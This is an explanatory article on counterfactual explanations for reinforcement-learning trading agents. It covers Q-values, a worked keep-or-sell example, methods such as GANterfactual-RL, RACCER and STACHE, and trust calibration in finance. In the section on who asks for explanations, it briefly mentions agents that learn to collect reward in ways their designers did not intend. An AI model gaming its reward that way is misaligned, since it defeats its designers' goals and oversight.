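# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning decisions and trust in financial AI

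## What does a trading agent learn, and what can be explained about it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions in sequence by trial and reward. Researchers and some financial firms use it to trade securities, divide money among assets, hedge options and set credit limits. Training usually produces a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why the program made a particular trade.

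One way to explain a trading agent's decision is with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the decision or its consequences. For example, the program would have kept the share if the market had been calmer. Such explanations are well established for one-off decisions such as loan refusals. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found few methods that apply them to reinforcement learning, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, repeats that judgement after reviewing more than 250 papers. In finance, a practical test of these explanations is whether they help people trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

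### One share, two actions

A trained trading program, usually called an agent, might hold one share and decide at the end of each month whether to keep or sell it. Its state is the information it has at that moment: last month's return, the share's volatility (how widely the price has been swinging) and whether it still holds the share. Its possible actions are keep and sell. After each action it receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula its designers chose in advance, such as the month's profit minus a penalty for risk. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

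Rewards can come late, so the agent has to compare whole streams of them. The standard sum, called the return in RL (not to be confused with the return on a share), is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that keeping a share loses 1 in the first month and gains 3 in the second. With γ at 0.9 the sum is −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, so keeping beats an alternative worth nothing, even though its first consequence is a loss.

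The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. It is an average over the many ways the future could go. One common training method, Q-learning, starts from rough guesses at these values and corrects them one experience at a time. Saulières gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

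Suppose the agent's current guess for the value of keeping the share is 2.0. It keeps the share, loses 1 that month and arrives in a new state, s′, whose best action it values at 4. The loss plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which is higher than the guess. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the guess moves a tenth of the way towards 2.6, to 2.06. After many such corrections, the agent picks the action with the higher value. The procedure stores only these adjusted values, not a reason for preferring one action to another.

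Suppose that for the agent with one share, training has ended with this gap between the two action values:

Q(keep) − Q(sell) = 0.5m − 0.2(v − 20)

Here m is last month's return in per cent and v is volatility in per cent. The first term is expected return. The agent has learned that a share that rose last month tends to keep rising. The second term is a risk penalty, which is zero when volatility is 20 per cent and grows by 0.2 for every percentage point above that. The agent keeps the share if the gap is positive and sells it if the gap is negative. With m = 2 and v = 30, expected return contributes 1 and the risk penalty subtracts 2, so the gap is −1 and the agent sells.

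Agents in the research literature are much bigger. Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, describe one in full for the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones index. Its state contains several features for each stock and a 900-entry covariance matrix, which shows how each stock's returns move with every other's. The action is a list of portfolio weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth over the period. A neural network turns the state into the weights, and nobody can identify which part of the network is the risk penalty.

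### Where finance uses reinforcement learning

Trade execution is the best-documented live use of RL in trading. A client asks a broker to buy or sell a large number of shares within a set time, and the broker splits the order into small pieces to avoid pushing the price against the client. RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, offers clients a platform called Aiden that does this with deep RL, in which a neural network represents the policy. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the algorithm decides at each step how many shares to trade and is rewarded for getting a good price relative to a benchmark. The bank launched the platform in 2020, according to RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden® Arrival*, and added a second algorithm two years later. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges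 of data driven learning in electronic trading* that their team at JPMorgan was already running the second generation of an RL engine for placing limit orders, which are orders to trade only at a stated price or better.

Hedging is a less clear-cut case of RL. A bank that has sold options trades other assets to protect itself against price moves. Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* that JP Morgan had automated this for part of its book of standard index options. It later reported in *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets* that the programme had gone live for a more complicated option whose terms reset on fixed dates. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the original deep hedging proposal as using a neural policy to replicate options under cost and risk constraints, which makes it at least a close relative of RL.

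The evidence on portfolio allocation and directional trading, the uses closest to the keep-or-sell agent, comes mostly from simulation. The evaluation in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026), for example, took place entirely in simulation, without execution delays, partly filled orders or the emergency controls a live system would need. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, found few audited records of AI trading with real money. Work on credit limits is at a similar research stage. Analysts have treated these limits as sequential decisions since at least 2003, according to *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015), and Charlier, Ormazabal and colleagues (2019), in *MQLV*, proposed a form of Q-learning that could personalise them.

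Surveys suggest wider use than these few named systems. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 66 of 352 financial firms reported using RL, compared with 147 using supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and 272 using generative AI. But some of those 66 firms may use RL for other purposes, such as marketing offers, so the count doesn't show how many let an RL agent trade.

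Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, applies a stricter standard and accepts a deployment only if there is documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards surrounded it and how the firm measured its effect. In his list of confirmed deployments, finance appears "only as a historical backtest", a test on past data. This is partly because he leaves portfolio choice and execution to other surveys. The banks' statements are decent evidence that their systems run, but much weaker evidence of how well they work. Still, execution has the features Rawat associates with successful RL, which are frequent decisions, dense records and a narrow task inside a system the firm already operates. The RL agents most likely to be handling real orders today therefore decide how to carry out a trade, while most of the research is about whether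 to make one.

### Three meanings of "why did it sell?"

When a trader asks why the agent sold the share, she may want to know what would have changed its action. The answer is a counterfactual state, an altered state, usually close to the real one, in which the policy would choose differently. With last month's return at 2 per cent, the agent would have kept the share at any volatility below 25 per cent.

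Or she may want to know what would have happened if the agent had kept the share. That is a counterfactual outcome, though Gajcin and Dusparic classify most methods for explaining it separately, as contrastive explanations. The gap of −1 is only a partial answer. It means the agent estimated that keeping the share was worth 1 less than selling it, added up over the whole future. That estimate may be wrong, and it doesn't show what the price would have done.

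She may also be asking what inside the policy produced the choice. For the small agent, she can read the answer from the formula: a penalty of 2 outweighed an expected return of 1. For a neural network, researchers have to approximate the answer. They can use feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, or fit a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the policy in a simpler form. Either method can be wrong about the network. How accurately an explanation describes the policy is called its faithfulness.

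People easily mistake one of these for another, and the mistake can be expensive. A second agent might follow a cruder rule and sell whenever volatility is above 25 per cent, whatever the return. In the state above, both agents sell, and both would have kept the share if volatility had been 24. A trader who is told "it would have kept the share if volatility had been below 25" learns something true of both agents but cannot tell which one she has. In a later month with a return of 6 per cent and volatility of 30, the original agent keeps the share, because 3 − 2 is positive, while the cruder one sells.

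Methods also differ in what they explain, and Saulières sorts the whole field by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the entire policy. Most of what follows from the keep-or-sell formula concerns a single action. This is the easiest of the three to write down, but it is often not what the person asking cares about.

### Harder than explaining a loan refusal

A model that classifies loan applications takes in one application and returns one answer. A refusal can often be explained by finding the smallest realistic change to the application that would turn it into an approval. An RL policy also takes in a list of numbers and returns an output, so the software that finds these changes can run on it too, but the resulting explanation is incomplete.

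A trading agent's state depends partly on its own earlier actions, whereas one loan application does not normally depend on the last. The agent holds a share today because it did not sell it last month. An execution agent that buys aggressively at three o'clock may be doing so because it fell behind schedule in the morning or to leave room for the close. Gajcin and Dusparic make the general point that the causes of an agent's decision can lie in its past or its future, and that an explanation confined to the current features misses them. They add that two states can have similar features but be far apart in execution, so a counterfactual state that looks like a small change may be one the agent could hardly have reached. The sequences of decisions are also long. Bacoyannis and colleagues put a game of chess at about 40 steps and a game of Go at about 200; a trading algorithm that reconsiders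 every second takes 3,600 steps an hour, and each step can involve several orders at once.

Chance causes a different problem. If the share rises 5 per cent in the month after the sale, selling may still have been the better choice, because the action value is an average over all the months that could have followed, and this one was good for the share. "What if it had kept the share?" can therefore refer to the average result of keeping in states like this one, or to the result in this particular month, given the news that actually arrived. Rawat notes that the second reading requires a full structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. Some policies are also random. If the agent sells with probability 0.7 in this state, a sale is partly due to chance, and an explanation of it should include that.

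When rewards are delayed, the immediate result of an action can be misleading. A trade that looks bad now could, as Bacoyannis and colleagues write, "turn out to be an excellent trade by the end of the day". An explanation that compares only the next minute or the next month may therefore cite a consequence that counted against the choice. The action value includes later rewards but adds them into one number, so nobody can tell from a gap of −1 whether the agent expected a crash next week or a slow decline over a year.

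A person may want to vary the agent's objectives instead of the state. In the keep-or-sell formula, the weight on risk is 0.2. If it had been under 0.1, the agent would have kept the share under the same market conditions. That explanation may be more useful to a client who cares less about risk than the designers did.

Methods for explaining loan models often judge whether an altered applicant is realistic by comparing it with the training data, but Gajcin and Dusparic point out that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of that data set. This is less of a problem in finance than in most fields, because researchers can check decades of market prices to see whether a given mix of returns and volatility has ever occurred. They still can't tell from those prices whether this agent, given its policy, would have been holding the share at the time.

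### Who asks, and what trust means

The developer is the first to ask for an explanation, usually before the system goes live, to find faults such as a policy that relies on a coincidence in the data or one that has learned to collect reward in ways its designers did not intend. To find these, an account of the policy's inner workings is more useful than a list of small changes to the input. A trader who supervises the agent must decide whether to allow a particular sale. Guan and Liu argue that explanation helps traders understand a strategy's potential risk, which is a broader need than understanding one trade.

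A risk officer has to judge how the agent would behave in markets that have not happened yet, and may not fully understand the agent to begin with. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* describes a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms. Three quarters were already using AI, and nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it. Outside suppliers had provided a third of the applications, which reduced understanding further. The client mostly wants to know whether handling the order differently would have got a better price. The supervisor wants to know this on behalf of all clients, and also wants assurance that the agent will not disrupt the market. Bacoyannis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in certain regions the operator must be able to explain how the agent's actions produce the best possible result for the client.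 A bank there needs some form of explanation to run the agent at all, whether or not it increases anyone's confidence.

Much of the literature gives trust as the purpose of explaining an agent's decisions. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the person follows that advice. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a trader may report little trust in the agent and still approve every sale because overriding it means paperwork. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong. If an explanation persuades the trader to approve more of the agent's sales, both sound and mistaken, it raises her trust and reliance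 without helping her tell good sales from bad ones.

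## What would have made the agent act differently?

One can find a counterfactual state by altering the inputs, running the trained policy again and checking whether the action changes, but many different alterations will change it. The keep-or-sell agent would have kept its share if volatility had been 24 per cent, or 3 per cent, or if last month's return had been 50 per cent. Methods for computing these explanations differ mainly in how they choose among the candidates.

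### The nearest input that changes the output

Many of the methods build on a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, to choose the candidate nearest to the real input. Their example is an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The applicant learns what would have made the difference without having to understand the model. To find the altered input x′, they minimise

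λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the user wants and d is a measure of distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output and the second is a penalty for straying from the facts. The number λ sets how much the first counts against the second. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to fit the data. This procedure holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, so the same optimisation software can do both.

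In the keep-or-sell example, f is the gap between the two action values, which is −1 when the return is 2 per cent and volatility is 30. The target is a gap of 0, the tipping point above which the agent keeps the share. If only the return may change and distance is measured in percentage points, then with λ at 1 the formula is smallest when nothing changes, because any move adds more distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 10 the best return is 3.8 per cent, and with λ at 100 it is 3.98, close to the tipping point of 4. This is why Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target.

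A neural network may have many such tipping points, and the optimiser can settle on one that is not the nearest. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting inputs and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people some of the others, since the smallest change is not always the most useful.

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations by three properties. Validity is whether the model gives the desired output for the altered input. Proximity is how similar the altered input is to the real one, and sparsity is how few features differ. Published sparsity scores are easy to misread because some researchers count the features that stay the same, so a higher score is better, while others count the features that change, so a lower score is better.

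### How the choice of distance changes the explanation

The agent would not have sold if volatility had been 25 per cent instead of 30, or if last month's return had been 4 per cent instead of 2. In percentage points, the change in return is smaller, at 2 points compared with 5 for volatility. But volatility may normally vary much more than returns do. If its standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is 15 points and that of the return is 4, the change in volatility is only 0.33 standard deviations and the change in return is 0.5, which makes the volatility change the smaller one. A trader shown the smallest change in percentage points would therefore learn that the share had not risen enough, while a trader shown the smallest change in standard deviations would learn that the market was too volatile, even though the sale is the same.

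The solution depends on the formula for the distance d as well as its units. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the solution with the smallest d puts the whole change into one input. If d is the sum of their squares, two small changes add less to d than one large one, so the solution spreads the change over both inputs. The results for the keep-or-sell agent follow.

| Distance | Return at the tipping point (%) | Volatility at the tipping point (%) |
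|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes, raw units | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Squared changes, raw units | 3.7 | 29.3 |
| Absolute changes, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| Squared changes, in standard deviations | 2.6 | 26.5 |

Every row is correct, and nothing in the policy favours one over another.

Wachter and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then looked for the change that would give each student exactly the average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above average. When the researchers measured distance by squared changes in raw units, the counterfactual student had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they allowed for the spread of each feature, grade averages barely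 changed and this student's exam score fell to 34. For another student, the raw distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

The recommended distance adds up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. This distance favours explanations that mention only a few features. The median absolute deviation is also less sensitive to extreme values than the standard deviation, which should help with market data, where a single crash can inflate the standard deviation.

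No version of this distance accounts for how the inputs move together. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variables as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. In a market, though, a sharp fall in volatility with no change in returns or any other input may be rare, even if the distance is short. Whoever builds the explanation decides which changes count as small, and the reader should know what they decided.

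### Generating a realistic state

Two inputs are easy to check by eye, but most RL agents take in far more. The smallest change that alters a large network's decision may consist of tiny adjustments scattered across its inputs that match no real situation. For example, the Dow Jones portfolio agent takes in a covariance matrix with 900 entries, and changing a few of them separately may produce a matrix that no thirty stocks could have.

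In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with agents that play Atari games from the screen image. When they applied an existing method to the pixels, it returned either the original image or one covered in snow-like specks, so they trained a set of networks to draw a complete new image instead.

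The method first divides the agent's network in two. The first part, A, turns a game image s into 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the last layer, π, turns those numbers into a probability for each action. The agent stays fixed from then on. A new network, the encoder, compresses the image into 16 numbers. A second, the discriminator, is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers, and the encoder is penalised when the prediction succeeds. The encoder therefore learns to store the parts of the scene that have little bearing on the action. A third network, the generator, redraws the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers reveal little about the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

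It remains to decide which probabilities to feed in. Simply giving the wanted action a probability of 1 can produce poor images, because the result may not resemble anything the agent normally outputs. Olson and colleagues therefore train one more pair of networks, an encoder E and a decoder D, to translate the agent's 256 numbers into a smoother space, where nearby points correspond to plausible internal states. To explain an image, they start at its point in that space, w₀ = E(A(s)), and move to a point w that minimises

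‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(D(w), a′))

where a′ is the wanted action. The first term keeps w close to the start, and the second falls as the wanted action becomes more probable. This is the same trade-off as in the loan example, carried out on the agent's internal numbers instead of its inputs. The decoder and the agent's last layer turn the final point into action probabilities, and the generator draws the picture.

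Thirty people rated images from the game *Space Invaders* for realism on a scale of 1 to 6. The generated images averaged 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real images and 1.93 for images from a simplified version of the method. Some of the failures were obvious, such as two submarines appearing in a submarine game whose training images never contained more than one.

Olson and colleagues also looked up the most similar stored image in which the agent had taken a different action. These images were always real, but even among 25 million, the nearest was sometimes very different from the original, such as one taken just after the game had restarted. A bank could search its price history for the most similar month in which the agent would have kept the share, but decades of monthly data contain only a few hundred months.

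This method's training does not ensure that the agent will choose the intended action when given the finished picture. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested the method on five agents and found that the pictures produced the intended action only 17 to 28 per cent of the time. The agents had five or six actions available, so choosing at random would have scored 17 to 20 per cent. The method's pictures did help people spot a faulty agent in Olson and colleagues' user study, but most of those tested in *GANterfactual-RL* were wrong about what the agent would do.

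Huber and colleagues treat the problem as one of translation, as in software that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leaves the background alone. They let the agent play, collect the states it meets and sort them into sets according to the action it chose. They then train a generator to translate a state from one set into another. Training penalises a translated state if it looks unreal or if a second network does not assign it to the target set. It also translates the state back and penalises any difference from the original, which discourages needless changes. When the team skipped two steps in preparing the data, removing duplicate states and balancing the number of examples per action, validity for one *Pacman* agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

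Validity ranged from 46 to 70 per cent with clean data for the three *Pacman* agents and less heavily processed data for the two *Space Invaders* agents, and each explanation took about a hundredth of a second. That is a large improvement, but at least 30 per cent of the explanations were still wrong about the agent. One likely cause is that training checks the generated states against a network that imitates the agent's choices imperfectly. A trading desk could avoid showing false explanations by running the real policy on each generated state and discarding the failures, though some decisions would then have no explanation.

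### Searching for a state the agent could reach

A state can be realistic and valid even if the agent had little chance of reaching it. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) addresses this by searching over sequences of actions. The method starts from the real state, tries out actions in a simulator and looks for a later state in which the policy chooses the wanted action. It scores each sequence A from state x with three penalties.

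- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would itself choose those actions, which the method estimates from their action values. This is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation, since it concerns only how typical the path is.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the policy chooses the wanted action at the end of the sequence. The method estimates it by running the same actions several times and counting.

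Despite the names, lower is better for all three. The total loss is their weighted sum:

L = αR + βF + γS

Suppose the keep-or-sell agent is about to sell a share, and a user wants to know what could lead it to prefer keeping the share. The agent will face the same choice next month only if it still holds the share, so the path begins with one "keep". If the longest path allowed is 20 actions, reachability is 1/20, or 0.05. The agent values keeping at 1 less than selling. Softmax, which converts values into probabilities, gives "keep" a probability of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, so fidelity is 0.73. If the agent prefers to keep the share at the end of 3 simulated months out of 10, stochastic certainty is 0.7. With equal weights, the loss is 1.48, and the search would look for a path with a lower loss.

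The example also shows why the method can be difficult to apply to markets. The agent cannot make the market calmer. It can only hold the share and wait, so the search results depend much more on the simulated market than on the agent's actions. The method suits an execution agent better, because its orders change how many shares it has left to trade and may move the price.

The search builds a tree, with states as nodes and actions as branches. In each round, it follows branches that have scored well, with some allowance for those it has rarely tried, then adds a branch for every action available at the end of the path. After 300 rounds, it keeps only the states in which the policy chooses the wanted action and returns the one with the lowest loss.

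Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small worlds. In the grid world, an agent on a five-by-five board has to line up with a dragon and shoot it, while trees and walls that can grow back get in the way. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid on which icy squares may stop it from moving. In the results below for fully trained agents, higher is better in the first four rows and lower is better in the rest.

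| Measure | Grid world: RACCER | Grid world: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual found | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
| Realistic | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Proximity | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Sparsity | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
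| Fidelity | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

RACCER has perfect validity because it discards every invalid candidate before reporting a result, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The comparison on the last three measures also favours RACCER, because any GANterfactual-RL state missing from the search tree automatically received the worst score, 1. A fairer comparison counts correct answers out of all the questions put to each method. RACCER still leads on that count, with 75.4 per cent against 58 per cent for GANterfactual-RL in the grid world, and about 81 per cent against 46 per cent in Frozen Lake.

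In the grid world, the search found nothing in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never have taken the wanted action, so there may have been nothing to find. The other 43, or 8.6 per cent of all cases, were real failures. In Frozen Lake there were 5 such failures in 400 cases. An empty result can therefore be useful, provided the user can tell whether the agent would never take the action or the search failed.

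The researchers also tested agents given a tenth of the usual training. Developers most need explanations for agents like these, which don't yet work properly. In the grid world, the share of realistic states from GANterfactual-RL fell from 76 to 47 per cent. RACCER's scores held up better, and Gajcin and Dusparic describe its performance as comparable to before, but in Frozen Lake it found a counterfactual in only 43.5 per cent of cases, down from about 81.

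### What the methods cost on a larger problem

The comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) used a task that looks more like a business operation. The self-adaptive system, meaning one that adjusts its own behaviour as conditions change, was a five-station simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step, the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station, which makes it much closer to a trading agent's state than a video game's state is.

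The team explained 100 decisions with GANterfactual-RL, RACCER and two faster variants of RACCER. The variants replace RACCER's search tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back to an earlier state and looks for past actions that would have led to one.

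| Method | Training time | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 50,000 s | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | none | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

Only GANterfactual-RL would be fast enough for an agent that trades every second, and it would need retraining whenever the agent's policy changed. An explanation that takes half a minute is fast enough when a client or a risk officer asks about a trade the next day.

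Each method found an explanation for 99 per cent of the decisions, but this test was easier than the one in the grid world because the user did not name a wanted action. Any different action counted, even moving nine bikes instead of ten. The same problem would arise with a portfolio agent, whose weights shift slightly with almost any change in the data. Anyone explaining why such an agent didn't act differently has to first decide how large a difference matters.

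The plausibility test was also lenient, since it checked only three rules about station capacity. The explanations were long, too. Even RACCER, which changed the fewest features, changed about 12 of the 38 on average. This is probably because it moves the system forward in time, which changes many features together. A list of 12 changes is much longer than a single condition such as "if volatility had been below 25 per cent". The team did not test the explanations on users.

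The RACCER methods also need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, an ability the team had to add to the bike simulation. In finance, a record of past prices is not enough, because it doesn't show how the market would have responded to different orders.

### Working back from the action the user expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) start with the action that the user thought the agent should take. Some RL agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues train a second network, a reverse world model, which estimates the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it.

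The method needs no extra data to train its reverse model. It takes the sequences of states and actions stored during the agent's training, removes the rewards, reverses the order and pairs each action with the state it produced. To explain a decision, a forward model predicts what the user's preferred action would have led to. The reverse model then works back from that outcome to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have been expected to take that action. In the experiments, an agent follows a made-up coffee recipe in a simple game world where someone has moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated picture shows the scene as the agent's training would have led it to expect.

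The result resembles a typical state in which the agent took that action, and need not be the nearest counterfactual state. For the keep-or-sell agent, it might be a calm month with a good return, even though a fall in volatility to just under 25 per cent would have been enough. The procedure, as Singh and colleagues describe it, also does not run the policy on the generated state to confirm the action.

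People who saw these pictures were better at identifying what had gone wrong. But the researchers deliberately trained the agents in unchanging surroundings, so that any alteration would cause trouble and the expected scene would be easy to define. They acknowledge that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and its forward model were trained, and may do poorly on states the agent seldom visited. In finance, those states would include crises, when people are especially likely to want an explanation.

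### How far the state can move without changing the action

When a state consists of a modest number of separate variables, a method can check every nearby state instead of relying on generated ones. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It measures distance in steps for numerical variables and counts any change in a category, such as colour, as 1. The algorithm runs the policy on all the states one step away, then continues outwards from those in which the action stayed the same. When the action changes, it records a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. Because it visits nearer states first, it is certain to find all the nearest counterfactuals, and every one of them is valid.

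An exact search removes the errors of the generative methods, but the user still has to choose how to measure distance, including the size of a step. If the keep-or-sell agent's return and volatility are rounded to whole percentage points, the nearest states in which it keeps the share are three steps away, at a return of 5% with volatility at 30% or a return of 4% with volatility at 29%. If volatility is recorded in steps of ten points, lowering it one step to 20% is enough, and the explanation no longer includes the return.

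The search also produces what Elashkin and Grumberg call a robustness region, the connected set of states around the real one in which the agent takes the same action. They tested this on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. When the fully trained taxi was driving south towards the passenger, the region contained 125 states. At the same point, a half-trained taxi drove the wrong way, and its region contained only the original state, so any change to the state altered its action. When the trained taxi was picking the passenger up, its region contained only 3 states, as it should, because a pickup only works in one place. A small region can mean either that the policy is fragile or that the action requires precision, and someone who knows the task has to decide which.

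The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. With 38 numerical features, there are 76 states one step away, 2,888 at two steps and 73,188 at three. Elashkin and Grumberg therefore offer a shorter version of the search that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

Each altered state inside the robustness region is a semifactual, a change that leaves the action the same. It can be used in an "even if" explanation, such as "even if volatility had been 26 per cent, the agent would still have sold". *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes changes the agent could have made from changes it could not. In its farming example, the agent can add more fertiliser but cannot make it rain. Similarly, a trading agent can change its holdings but usually not the market's volatility. The paper's method treats both kinds equally, and the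 paper leaves open how each affects people's understanding.

Semifactuals, or "even if" explanations, can distinguish policies that look identical from a counterfactual alone. The cruder agent, which uses only volatility, would have sold even if last month's return had been 10 per cent, while the original agent would have kept the share. A trader who sees both the counterfactual and the semifactual can tell which agent she has.

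### Changing the policy instead of the state

A developer or risk officer may be more interested in how the agent would have to change than in how the market would. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, a method that looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. The method adjusts the policy towards the target return and penalises departures from the original action probabilities. Comparing the two policies then shows the states in which the agent has to behave differently.

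*BXRL* proposes using the same approach for particular kinds of behaviour. In its driving example, reducing collisions might require the agent to slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead, but change almost nothing in other situations. For an execution agent, the equivalent would be the smallest change in behaviour that cuts trading costs by a given amount. The weight on similarity needs tuning for each task, and different starting points can lead to different policies that are equally close to the original. A risk officer would therefore benefit from running the search more than once before asking the developers to change the agent.

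## What would another action have led to?

A trader who asks what would have happened if the agent had kept the share is asking about a different action in the same state. The most direct way to answer her is to restore that state in a simulator, make the agent keep the share and see what happens. This gives an estimate for similar months. Estimating what would have happened in that particular month requires a causal model.

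### Forcing the second-best action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a method called COViz that does this for agents driving a car on a simulated motorway. At each step the agent can move one lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. COViz runs the agent through the simulator and repeats these steps in every state it reaches:

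1. Save the state and rank the available actions by Q-value.
2. Take the second-best action instead of the best.
3. Let the policy choose all later actions until k steps have passed, and store the path.
4. Return to the saved state, take the best action and go on to the next state.

The viewer watches a video of the agent's drive, with a red rectangle showing where the car would have gone after the second-best action. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 drives for each agent and set the path length, k, to 7 steps. The paths don't have time to separate if k is too small, but later decisions cause most of the difference between them if it is too large. They chose the second-best action because they consider it the agent's most likely alternative, but the method also works with the worst action or one the user picks.

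Two hundred drives produce far more pairs of paths than anyone would watch, so COViz ranks the states by importance and shows the top four:

I(s) = |V(c) − V(f)|

Here c is the state the agent reaches k steps after its own choice, f is the state it reaches k steps after the forced action, and V is the total future reward the agent expects from a state. Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking states by the gap in Q-value between actions. In the states this ranking selected, the agent went straight back to its original path after the forced action, and the two paths looked almost identical.

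The formula would need changing for a trading agent because it leaves out rewards collected along the way. Suppose the simulator forces the keep-or-sell agent to keep its share, the price falls 20 per cent, and the policy sells a month later. Seven months on, the agent holds no share on either path and faces the same market in both, so the importance is zero despite the loss. Adding up the rewards along each path would fix this.

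Chance is a bigger obstacle. If the volatility of 30 per cent is an annual figure, a typical monthly swing is about 8.7 per cent. If the simulator also gives the share an average gain of 0.5 per cent a month, the share rises in only 52 per cent of simulated months, so one video of the alternative is almost as likely to show a fall as a rise. It would take about 1,200 simulated months to distinguish the average gain from zero with reasonable confidence. A trader would learn more from the spread of outcomes over many runs than from a single pair of paths.

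### Comparing actions by type of reward

A simulated path shows where an action leads, but not which of its consequences made the agent prefer it or avoid it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, get at this by splitting the reward into types that people can understand, such as profit and risk. The agent learns a separate action value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary one:

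Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, researchers subtract the two actions' values for each type of reward and show the differences as a bar chart. In the keep-or-sell example, keeping the share scores +1 for expected return and −2 for risk compared with selling. The agent therefore sells even though it predicts that the price will rise. A trader who sees only the sale could easily conclude that the agent predicts a fall.

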